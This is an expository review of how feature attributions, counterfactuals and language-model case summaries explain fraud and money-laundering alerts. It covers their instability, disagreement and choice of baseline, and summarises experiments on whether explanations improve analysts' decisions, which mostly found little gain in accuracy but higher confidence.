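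The analyst usually cannot judge whether an explanation is stable, because the screen shows one explanation for one case. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* with a model that predicts heart disease. Among similar patients of almost the same age, the SHAP value for age was positive for some and negative for others. In another example, SHAP values rose with age across similar patients, but making one patient older with everything else fixed lowered the predicted risk. The attributions for other inputs had also changed, which the chart for age did not show.

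Counterfactual explanations, such as the €20,000 limit for the building firm's withdrawals, have a similar weakness. An analyst would naturally assume that the same limit applies next month, or to a similar firm, but with a complex model it may not. Günther and colleagues propose that the provider of an explanation should attach a card stating the range of cases for which it holds. This gives the work to the party with access to the model, although an honest provider would sometimes have to write that the explanation supports no useful conclusion.

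### When two methods give different reasons

Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same score. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen two explanations of a loan denial disagree on whether a bankruptcy was a reason for or against the refusal.

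The interviewees cared about which inputs came top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the score. They did not expect the numbers to match, because LIME and SHAP use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' concerns into measures. If one method lists amount, new payee and night-time as the top three reasons for an alert, and another lists amount, country and new payee, two of the three inputs appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only amount has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3.

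The researchers applied these measures to six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across different kinds of model. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The samples were small, but the participants worked with such tools, and a fraud analyst would have even less basis for choosing.

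There may be no single best attribution method. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that each method's definition of importance depends on mathematical choices, such as what it means for an input to be absent and which nearby cases count as similar. Methods based on different choices measure different things, so it usually makes little sense to ask which one is correct. Sarpong and Commey also cite a proof that no attribution method can have every property one might reasonably want.

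Some disagreements reveal a fault. Uddin and Aziz applied two SHAP methods to the same LSTM and found a correlation of only 0.49 between their rankings of the inputs. Both methods are meant to estimate the same kind of quantity, so the low correlation suggests that at least one was a poor approximation or that their settings differed. A bank could investigate and fix either problem. A disagreement between LIME and SHAP may have no fix, so the bank has to choose a method and record the choice before a complaint arrives, to prevent it from picking whichever reason looks best afterwards.

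Deliberate deception is also possible, since people who control a model can make its explanations hide what it really relies on.

### Compared with whom?

A SHAP attribution explains the difference between one score and the average score of a comparison group. Sarpong and Commey list several common choices for this group, including a row of zeros, the population average and a sample of the training data. Changing the comparison group can change the top reason even when the model, the payment and the score stay the same.

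In the invented alert, the 30 points for the amount and 20 for the new payee were in effect relative to small payments to familiar payees. Suppose the bank instead compares the payment with those of customers whose payments also go to familiar payees but are large three times out of four.

When SHAP leaves out the amount, it now fills the gap with amounts from this group. For a new payee, three-quarters of those amounts produce a score of 60 and one-quarter produce 20, for an average of 50. When SHAP leaves out both inputs, three-quarters produce 30 and one-quarter produce 10, for an average of 25.

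| What the model has to go on | Compared with customers who make small payments | Compared with customers who often pay large sums |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 10 | 25 |
| Amount only | 30 | 30 |
| New payee only | 20 | 50 |
| Amount and new payee | 60 | 60 |
| **Attribution to amount** | **30** | **7.5** |
| **Attribution to new payee** | **20** | **27.5** |

The new attributions again average the two possible orders:

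- Amount: ((30 − 25) + (60 − 50)) / 2 = 7.5
- New payee: ((50 − 25) + (60 − 30)) / 2 = 27.5

They add up to 35, the difference between 25 and 60. The top reason has switched from the amount to the payee, but both charts are correct. The first chart explains why the payment scores higher than a small routine payment, and the second why it scores higher than the usual payments of a customer who often moves large sums.

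The difference could affect a review. If the customer is a company that pays large invoices every week, an analyst who sees "amount: +30" may conclude that the model does not account for the company's usual payments and close the alert. The second chart would have pointed the analyst to the payee, which was the unusual part. For the building firm, 25 cash withdrawals may look extraordinary compared with a salaried household's, but much less so compared with those of other builders.

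A related choice arises when inputs are linked, such as the number of cash withdrawals and the total withdrawn. Some versions of SHAP replace one input and hold the other fixed, which can produce an impossible customer who made 25 withdrawals totalling €40. Others use only replacement values that fit the remaining inputs, which can assign importance to an input that the model barely uses. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two approaches are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are independent, which is rare in payment data.

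Outsiders cannot easily establish how many dashboards disclose their comparison group. *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, for example, describes a money-mule system built by the Singapore bank OCBC. It names the SHAP method and the number of inputs that feed each summary, but no comparison group for the attributions. The language model that writes the summaries also receives the median and the 90th percentile of each input "across all cases". The bank's training data contained one confirmed mule for every five other customers, so if these benchmarks come from that data, "higher than typical" in a summary does not mean higher than the bank's typical customer.

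With a one-line label, such as "compared with business customers of similar size", the analyst would know what comparison the chart shows. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to report such choices in their papers, and a bank could do the same on its screens.

### Summaries written by language models

When a language model summarizes attributions in prose, the attributions may misdescribe the risk score, and the summary may misdescribe the attributions. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns that such summaries can be plausible without being faithful to the underlying model.

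At OCBC, evaluators compared three language models on 20 confirmed money-mule alerts. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. The model the bank chose, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 4.20 for factual accuracy, against 3.65 and 2.55 for the others. The most common errors included exaggerated attributions, some of them ten times too large, and misreadings of the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. These errors occurred despite instructions in the prompt to cite only the evidence supplied.

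Omissions were a bigger problem for the chosen model. It scored only 2.90 for completeness, which measured whether the summary covered the signals an analyst would expect. The bank gives the language model only 10 of the 280 inputs, those with the largest attributions. The prompt also asks for suspicious patterns and red flags but not for evidence that the customer might be innocent, so a summary could be one-sided even if every sentence in it were true.

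One of the published examples appears to contain a subtler mistake. The summary states that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that someone may be using established accounts for crime. The most influential input in the bank's model is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the 32 years are probably the customer's age. If so, the language model wrongly presented the customer's age as the age of the accounts. Analysts confirmed that the customer was a mule, so the verdict was right even though at least one of the reasons was probably wrong, and checking only the outcomes would not reveal the error.

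The bank has people review the summaries periodically, and its analysts said the summaries made triage easier. The ratings covered only 20 alerts, all on confirmed mules, so they don't show how the summaries read when the customer is honest.

### Testing a language model's own reasons

Some systems also let the language model recommend what to do with an alert. Torres and colleagues built a system to test whether the reasons the model writes are the ones that drove its recommendation.

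For each alert, the software collects policy documents, customer details, the alert trigger, transactions and similar past cases. The language model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert and cites items from this evidence by their identifiers. If a cited item does not exist, or an amount or date conflicts with the records, a checking program rejects the answer and the language model tries again.

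The next checks are counterfactual. The language model proposes small changes to the facts it identified as important, and a separate set of rules or a simple scoring model determines whether each change should alter the outcome. The language model then reviews the altered case, and its reasons should change to match. In another check, the system removes a piece of evidence that the language model cited as critical. If the reasons and recommendation do not change as expected, the model probably did not rely on that evidence.

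The main dataset, SynthAML, contains over 16 million synthetic transactions and 20,000 alerts, generated from a statistical model of confidential data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. Torres and colleagues also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns. Where the data had dates, they trained on the earliest 70% of alerts and tested on the latest 20%.

| Measure | Language model alone | With evidence retrieval | With retrieval and counterfactual checks |
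|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious (precision) | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts escalated (recall) | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Citations that point to a real item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited evidence supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Correct response when key evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Errors in amounts, dates or order of events | 11% | 6% | 3% |
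| Invented policy | 14% | 5% | 2% |

The language model alone did worse than a conventional graph model, which had 46% precision and 71% recall. Retrieval accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy and citations. The counterfactual checks added less to these but considerably more to faithfulness.

An explanation can cite real evidence that doesn't support it or that didn't affect the system's output. In the full system, almost every citation pointed to a real item, but about one sentence in eight lacked support in the evidence it cited. When the researchers removed key evidence, the system failed to respond properly about a quarter of the time. An analyst can catch an unsupported sentence by opening the cited record. Finding a stated reason that didn't affect the output requires running the case again without the evidence, which an ordinary dashboard doesn't offer.

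The rise in precision from 49% to 53% could be due to chance, because the paper does not give the number of test alerts or report margins of error. It also does not name the language models. The system rejects bad citations before anyone scores its output, so a high citation score partly confirms that the filter works. The test data are easier to work with than a bank's files would be, because the researchers wrote the policy documents themselves and generated the past-case notes from structured data. They also had to convert the labels "suspicious" and "normal" into the three recommendations. They acknowledge that expert reviewers should assess the explanations and that the results may not carry over to real banks.

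A separate scorer judges whether a change would alter the outcome, so a counterfactual such as "without this transfer, the alert would be dismissed" may partly describe that scorer. The removal test is better evidence of faithfulness because it reruns the language model itself. But it shows only that the model responds to the evidence, which might be for a reason other than the one in its explanation.

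### What the analyst can check

A dashboard shows all its claims on one screen, often in the same typeface, but an analyst can verify some in seconds and cannot verify others.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the analyst can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input value | "The firm made 25 cash withdrawals." | Count them in the account | Whether the withdrawals had an innocent purpose |
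| Cited document | "Bank policy treats undocumented loans as a warning sign." | Open the policy and read the passage | Whether the citation influenced the recommendation |
| Attribution | "Cash withdrawals contributed 80% of the score." | Whether the input value is right, but not the 80% | Faithfulness, stability and the comparison group, which the model team has to test |
| Calibration | "A score of 0.97 means a 97% chance." | Nothing from a single alert | Whether about 97 in 100 such alerts prove sound |
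| Verdict | "This is probably money laundering." | The facts behind it | Whether a crime took place |

Input values are the easiest to check, provided the dashboard describes them in terms that match the records. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* gives the example of a reason stating that an account's one-hour transaction velocity rose sixfold and that within thirty minutes it sent money to seven new counterparties. An analyst can confirm both facts from the transaction list. A heading such as "unusual velocity: +0.34" describes the same behaviour but doesn't tell the analyst what to look for.

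Calibration is how closely the scores match real frequencies. A bank can test it by grouping many alerts with similar scores and counting how many proved sound. In OCBC's tests, scores of 0.8 and above differed from the observed rate by about 2 percentage points on average. That result covers only cases the bank had reviewed, and some of the labels came from analysts' own decisions, so it partly measures agreement between the model and the analysts.

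Uddin's results show why an overall calibration figure can mislead. XGBoost's average calibration error across all transactions was less than half a percentage point, because almost all of them were low-risk. Among the riskiest fifteenth, the model predicted a fraud rate of 35%, and the actual rate was 31%. For the LSTM, the predicted rate was 32% and the actual rate was 25%. Almost all the transactions analysts review have high scores, so a bank should report calibration for the scores they see. It could show the result next to each score, for example "of the last 200 alerts in this range, 61 were confirmed as fraud", to help analysts decide how much weight to give the score.

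The verdict depends on evidence that may not be on the screen. In the building firm's case, the analyst can confirm the withdrawals, the five transfers and the missing loan documents. But even a correct attribution would not show where the loan money came from.

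## Experiments with fraud analysts and alert reviewers

The most direct way to test an explanation is to have people review similar alerts with and without one, and compare their decisions. Reviewers need to see the risk score in both cases, because otherwise any difference could come from the score. Few researchers have run this test with professional alert reviewers, and the most realistic evidence comes from three fraud analysts reviewing one online merchant's payments.

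### Students reviewing simulated alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes an early test that used students instead of analysts. It included two experiments with 159 people who had a basic knowledge of machine learning. Van Ipenburg worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank, but the data did not involve payments. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates looked at census records of people whom a model had flagged as earning more than $50,000 a year. They judged whether each flag was right, as an analyst does with an alert.

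Each student judged ten records twice, first with the model's confidence score and then with a SHAP chart added. They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it. Because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference larger than their chosen margin of five percentage points. The students also reported almost the same mental effort with and without the chart.

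This design may have hidden some benefit, because students might be reluctant to change an answer they had just given. In the second experiment, participants therefore saw all the information at once. The 57 participants, mostly graduate students, judged predictions about school pupils' mathematics results, with the chart for only half the cases. Weerts and colleagues had also asked 20 other students which way each input should push the prediction, to see whether charts that matched human intuition helped more.

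The charts had no significant effect on accuracy, whether or not they matched intuition. This result is much less precise than the first, since the data are compatible with the chart either halving the odds of a right answer or more than doubling them.

The charts changed the reasons participants wrote down. For one pupil, 2 of 20 people without the chart mentioned the number of absences, compared with 11 of 29 people with it. Weerts and colleagues found shifts of this kind in five of fourteen cases. The charts drew attention to inputs that people would otherwise have ignored, which is one way an explanation could help, but participants' answers were not measurably better.

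*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), a later paper by the same researchers, describes a dashboard that plots similar past alerts and shows which of them proved fraudulent. Four Rabobank fraud analysts tried it and rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7 on average. The researchers did not measure these analysts' decisions, so the evidence that the dashboard could improve decisions comes from a simulation. The simulated analyst became more suspicious of an alert when more of the similar past cases were fraud. On the bank's data, this analyst ranked alerts better than the model's own score did, but typically needed about 20 past cases to do so.

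### Three analysts and a half-fraudulent sample

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested explanations on real fraud reviews. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Three experienced analysts reviewed 1,300 card payments to an online retailer. The payments all had scores in the middle band, where the retailer's model was unsure, and the researchers chose them so that half were fraudulent.

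The experiment had three stages, always in the same order. The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction data. They then reviewed 200 with the data and the model's score, and finally 900 with the data, the score and an explanation. LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter each supplied the explanations for 300 payments. Each explanation listed the six inputs with the largest attributions in plain words, showing those that pointed to fraud in red and those that pointed away from it in green. The three methods shared one layout so that analysts would respond to the content rather than the design.

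| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per payment | Agreement between analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 0.30 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 0.15 |

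Half the payments were fraudulent, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. Analysts who saw the score were barely more accurate than that, though they were 15 seconds faster than with the data alone. Explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Jesus and colleagues used a 10% significance level, meaning a one-in-ten chance of finding a difference where none exists. Most researchers use 5%. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, so it was significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The recovery with explanations was not significant at either level. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect differences of 15 percentage points, and the largest recovery was under 9.

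The agreement column shows Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when reviewers always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. It was calculated only from payments that all three analysts reviewed, about an eighth of each sample (some 25 to 38 payments). Jesus and colleagues suspected that this was too few, so the jump from −0.02 to 0.53 is weak evidence of a real difference in agreement.

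The three methods produced very different explanations. LIME used only 34 of the 111 inputs across all its explanations, and one input appeared in about 90% of them. SHAP used 89 inputs and TreeInterpreter 107. For the same payment, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared an average of 53% of their listed inputs, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. The disagreement that data scientists reported in interviews also occurs in a fraud model that a merchant uses every day.

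In questionnaires, the analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster, and they were slowest with it. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the analysts disliked its repetitiveness. Yet LIME also had the lowest false positive rate and the highest agreement of the three. Its charts hardly change from one payment to the next, so analysts may find them easy to ignore, or the charts may lead them all toward the same decision.

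### What a wrong decision costs

Accuracy ignores the money at stake, so Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, as the main measure. They estimated what each outcome is worth per dollar of the payment:

- An approved honest payment brings in $1 now and an expected $3 from the customer's later purchases, $4 in total.
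- A blocked honest payment has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer. The expected loss is 0.5 × $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $0.80.
- An approved fraud costs $3, because the merchant loses more than the payment itself.
- A blocked fraud neither earns nor loses anything.

The regret for a set of payments is therefore:

Regret = (0.8 × value of honest payments blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all honest payments)

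Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100, of which 3 are fraudulent. The 17 honest payments could bring in 17 × $400 = $6,800. Each missed fraud costs $300 and each wrongly blocked sale costs $80.

| Mistakes | Accuracy | Loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missed fraud and two blocked sales | 85% | $300 + $160 = $460 | 6.8% |
| Three missed frauds | 85% | $900 | 13.2% |

Both analysts make three mistakes in 20 decisions, but one costs the merchant almost twice as much. (The paper lists the fraud weight as −3 because a missed fraud reduces revenue. In the calculation of losses it has to count as +3.)

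By the same figures, an analyst should block a $100 payment when its chance of being fraudulent is above about 21%, because blocking is then cheaper on average than approving. At 21%, approving the payment has an expected cost of 0.21 × $300 = $63, and blocking it has an expected cost of 0.79 × $80, also about $63. An analyst who blocks only the payments that are more likely fraudulent than honest would approve too many payments by the merchant's own figures.

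Some of the weights are rough. Customers returned 2.3 times a year on average, which supports the estimate of future purchases, but the 50% chance of losing a sale is a guess. Amarasinghe and colleagues recalculated regret with other values, such as fraud costs between one and six times the payment. None of the combinations produced a significant difference between the conditions.

### The same analysts, with placebos

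The repeat experiment used the same merchant and the same three analysts, but none of them saw a payment they had reviewed before. This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the merchant's normal review queue. Analysts could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 payments.

Amarasinghe and colleagues added two placebo explanations, which look like real ones but contain no useful reasons. One listed inputs picked at random. The other listed facts with no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp, the house number or whether the amount contained a 4, and marked each one red or green at random. An analyst could confirm all of these facts from the order, so this second placebo was checkable in a trivial sense.

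| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Escalated | Seconds per payment | Seconds without escalation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 44 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 38 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 48 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 49 |
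| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 42 |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 49 |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 53 |

The score made analysts 28 seconds faster and raised their accuracy by almost 6 points. It did not significantly change regret, because the analysts mainly stopped blocking honest customers and missed as much fraud as before. Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations, because Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for each escalated payment to represent the senior colleague's work. Without this penalty, the time fell only from about 44 seconds to 38 (last column).

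Explanations did not significantly change regret, accuracy, recall or the escalation rate compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed the analysts down by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by 14, while the 6-second slowdown with LIME was not significant. Without the escalation penalty, SHAP and TreeInterpreter still added about 10 seconds per payment, and the placebos added at least as much. Much of the delay may therefore come from having another panel to read, whatever it contains.

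LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret. Analysts approved more payments with LIME, which raises accuracy when most payments are legitimate but loses money when some are fraudulent. Even so, no condition reached the 85% accuracy an analyst would get by approving every payment.

Recall fell from 49% with the score alone to around 40% with each real explanation. A true decline would be a serious problem, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, too few to tell whether the difference was due to chance.

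Analysts reported more confidence even though their decisions did not improve. They gave the top rating, "I'm sure", to 12% of their decisions with the data alone, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases over the score alone were significant for TreeInterpreter and LIME. Ratings of the information on the screen rose similarly.

When analysts saw placebo explanations, their confidence fell back to about what it was with the score alone. They also rated the information as worse than when they had no explanation, although the underlying data were the same, so they could evidently tell a sensible explanation from nonsense. But they did not escalate more payments, and their regret stayed about the same. The content of the explanation affected how analysts felt about their decisions much more than it affected the decisions.

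These ratings may also be unstable. The analysts liked LIME least in 2021, but when the same three people took part again, they were most confident with LIME and rated it highest for information.

### What the analysts said

Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the analysts afterwards and found that each used the explanations differently. One treated them as pointers to parts of the data and took them more seriously when they matched past experience. Another stopped reading them once they failed to make sense, and worked faster as a result. The third read each one carefully and checked it against the data, but expected to work faster as trust developed.

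The careful checking may have exaggerated the delay. The researchers suspect that at least some analysts checked listed values they would not have had time to check in their normal work. One analyst also found the experiment less stressful than live review because there were fewer payments to review.

The analysts wanted explanations they could easily check against the rest of the data and compare with their team's past decisions. They also wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been. One suggested putting all the important information in one window to avoid scrolling. An average may hide the differences between the three analysts, since an explanation that helps someone who uses it to decide where to look could waste the time of someone who checks every line.

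### Why the two studies disagree

The 2021 study suggests that showing analysts a score reduces their accuracy and that adding explanations recovers much of the loss. In the repeat study, the score improved accuracy and adding explanations did not improve it further. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different results to the design of the earlier study, especially its artificial proportion of fraud cases. They also say the earlier paper found that explanations significantly improved accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues state that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The two studies therefore disagree less about explanations than they appear to.

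The share of fraud does matter. Analysts who are used to seeing mostly honest payments approve most of what they see, and this habit costs far more accuracy when half the payments are fraudulent. A simple calculation can separate this effect from the analysts' behaviour. It takes the recall and false positive rate from the 2021 study and works out what accuracy they would have produced with 15% fraud:

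Accuracy = 0.15 × recall + 0.85 × (1 − false positive rate)

| What the analysts saw | 2021 accuracy, 50% fraud | 2021 accuracy, recalculated for 15% fraud | Accuracy in the repeat, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |

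Four of the five rows are now within about 3 points of the repeat, but the score alone differs by 10 points. The benefit of explanations in the 2021 study was an improvement on that one poor result, which came from only 200 payments. The recalculation also reverses another headline result of 2021, that analysts decided best with the data alone. At a realistic share of fraud, all three explanation methods would have scored slightly higher.

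It is unclear why the analysts did so badly with the score in 2021. Chance probably played a part. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unusual mix of payments may itself have worsened the analysts' judgement, because they expected less fraud. In the repeat, the analysts could also escalate doubtful cases and had already taken part in a similar experiment.

### Replacing the analysts with models

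An explanation could fail because it contains nothing useful or because analysts do not use what it contains. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* by using machine learning models in place of analysts. They trained each model on 1,000 of the merchant's payments to predict fraud from what an analyst would see, then tested it on 500 others.

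Regret was 7.1% for stand-ins given TreeInterpreter explanations, 8.1% for those given SHAP, 10.3% for those given LIME and 9.7% for one given no explanations. The margins of error overlapped, so the results did not clearly show that any of the explanations added information. This fits the proof by Guo and colleagues that such explanations add nothing for an ideal reasoner. But a stand-in is far from ideal, and with 1,000 training examples it may have missed some information in the explanations.

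Martin and colleagues report that the merchant's own fraud model would have had a regret of 16.4% on the payments in the LIME condition, compared with 10.2% on those in the TreeInterpreter condition and 10.9% on those in the SHAP condition. The LIME payments were probably harder to judge or more expensive to get wrong, which may explain why analysts had their highest regret with LIME.

Explanations might save time if they replaced the full payment record, even if they only add time when shown alongside it. When the researchers hid the payment and gave the stand-in only the score and the TreeInterpreter explanation, its regret barely changed, from 7.1% to 7.2%. Six well-chosen inputs contained nearly everything the stand-in could use from all 112. LIME did much worse in this test, with a regret of 15.2%. The interviews also give some reason for doubt, since the analysts considered many inputs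 about equally important when a payment was honest. Nobody has tested replacing the record with an explanation on real analysts.

### Limits of the merchant experiments

It is difficult to know from three analysts how others would behave. Hundreds of payments per condition give a good estimate of how these three responded, and the results held when Amarasinghe and colleagues adjusted for differences between the analysts. But a team of beginners might learn more from explanations, or follow them too readily.

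Another weakness is that the analysts always saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations. Practice usually makes people faster, so the delay with explanations is probably real and may be an underestimate. The effect on confidence is harder to interpret, because confidence might have grown with experience anyway. But confidence fell when the placebos appeared at the end, which suggests that experience was not the whole cause.

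Every payment had a score in the range where the model was uncertain. This is realistic for the merchant, whose software decides clearer cases automatically. But the score rarely gave analysts a firm recommendation, so neither study shows how often they followed the model when it was wrong. In money-laundering monitoring, analysts often review the highest scores, where the model is more confident and they could be more inclined to follow it.

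The analysts also did not find out during the experiment which decisions were right. At work, they receive regular feedback on their performance and on specific mistakes. They might learn from this feedback when to trust an explanation, a benefit that a short experiment would not capture.

Explanations may still affect regret, even though the differences were not significant. Martin and colleagues' 90% margins of error run from about 7% to 11% for the score alone and from 8% to 12% for SHAP. On these figures, SHAP could plausibly have cut regret by about 2 points or raised it by about 3, and either change would matter to a merchant. Only the students' first experiment included a formal test for equivalence.

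The results apply most directly to feature attributions in card fraud. The analysts spent about a minute on each payment and did not see counterfactuals, network graphs or written case summaries. A money-laundering analyst who spends an hour on an alert has more time to follow up a lead, so ten seconds of extra reading would hardly matter. The researchers also did not check whether an outsider could follow the finished cases, so the study did not test accountability.

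### Later experiments

A more recent experiment fixes some of these problems. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 reviews from 37 people and randomly varied the explanation shown with each case. Five of the participants were professional fraud analysts, and most of the others knew machine learning well. Participants reviewed real card payments as well as public data on loans, incomes and health risks in pregnancy. Several of the researchers again worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and so has little reason to understate the value of explanations. This makes its repeated negative results more credible.

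Participants saw a score and could inspect the full record. In most cases they also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions with a short text. The researchers compared a condition that had no explanation with eight versions of the Shapley method, which differ in what they substitute for a missing input.

None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy, and none reliably shortened the slowest reviews. Three raised confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 1.5 to 1.6. That would raise a 50% chance of reporting strong confidence to about 60%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the rise in confidence as consistent, but for several versions it was too small to distinguish from chance.

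The version that participants found clearest was not among the three that raised confidence most. Explanations that did better on the standard technical tests, including tests of faithfulness, were not clearer to participants and did not make them more confident. Explanations that concentrated on a few inputs tended to lower confidence, although designers often assume that shorter is better. A bank therefore cannot use technical tests to predict how analysts will respond, but it still needs them to find out whether an explanation is true.

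Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a risk of automation bias. The concern is reasonable, but they do not report how often people followed wrong scores with and without explanations, which would test it directly. They found that participants were much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was further from the truth. Participants may have been following the model, or the same cases may have been hard for both them and the model.

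The experiment also included too few professionals to show how they differ from other people. The five analysts were about 12% faster than the other participants in a typical review but no more accurate, and the reviews covered several subjects outside their expertise.

Most of the evidence on money laundering consists of ratings. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, Na, Park and colleagues (2026) asked 24 experts to compare two kinds of explanation for suspicious cryptocurrency transactions. One listed influential inputs. The other used a chain of increasingly specific signs to connect the transaction to a known type of scheme, such as splitting funds among many accounts. The experts rated the second kind significantly higher for trustworthiness, usefulness and clarity.

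This preference makes sense because investigators think in terms of schemes, not model inputs. But a language model generated the labels that form the chain, and a familiar story can be convincing even when it is wrong. The researchers did not measure whether the experts made better decisions with the chain.

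## Experiments in other tasks: accuracy, overreliance and felt responsibility

Few fraud analysts have taken part in experiments on explanations, but thousands of other people have. They judged car prices, loan applicants, meals and mazes with AI advice that sometimes came with an explanation. These tasks are less like a bank's work, but the larger samples let researchers detect smaller effects, and the artificial settings let them control how often the AI was wrong.

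### The average effect on accuracy

Haag pooled the results of 27 articles in a meta-analysis, giving more weight to the more precise studies. In every study, people chose between fixed options. In one of the articles, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), participants predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. The AI's predictions tended to help them, but explanations of the predictions added no specific benefit.

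Scores from different tasks are hard to compare directly, so Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average score with explained AI − average score in the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely participants' scores spread around the average. If it is 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points. This conversion is only a guide, because scores vary more by luck when participants judge few cases, and the same gain in accuracy then produces a smaller SMD.

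| Explained AI compared with | Participants | SMD | 95% margin of error | Gain if the standard deviation is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 points |
| AI without explanations | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 points |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction. A vendor that compares analysts given AI predictions and explanations with analysts who have no AI could report a large improvement to which the explanations contributed almost nothing.

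Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems were poor descriptions of how researchers assigned people to groups and the removal of participants afterwards. The SMD for adding explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with a margin of error from −0.01 to 0.15.

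The average effect in Haag's low-risk studies is small and its margin of error is narrow (−0.04 to 0.14), so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely for tasks of this kind. The merchant's fraud experiments, by contrast, were too small to rule out a useful gain or a serious loss.

### Differences between explanations and between studies

Haag also compared three types of explanation with unexplained AI.

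| Type of explanation | SMD | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only the result for feature attributions is distinguishable from zero. The margins for the other two types are wide, and differences of this size between the three could easily arise by chance, so the table does not show that feature attributions are the best type. It also has no row for case summaries written by language models, so a bank cannot assume that the 0.09 average applies to them.

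An average can hide large effects in opposite directions, so Haag also measured I², the share of the variation between results that exceeds what chance would produce. For the comparison with unexplained AI, I² was 50%. It fell to 15% when Haag removed five unusual results, while the average effect stayed at about 0.10. Most of the experiments therefore found similar, small effects, and a few exceptions account for much of the spread. Differences in context probably explain the exceptions, but the analysis cannot establish which differences mattered.

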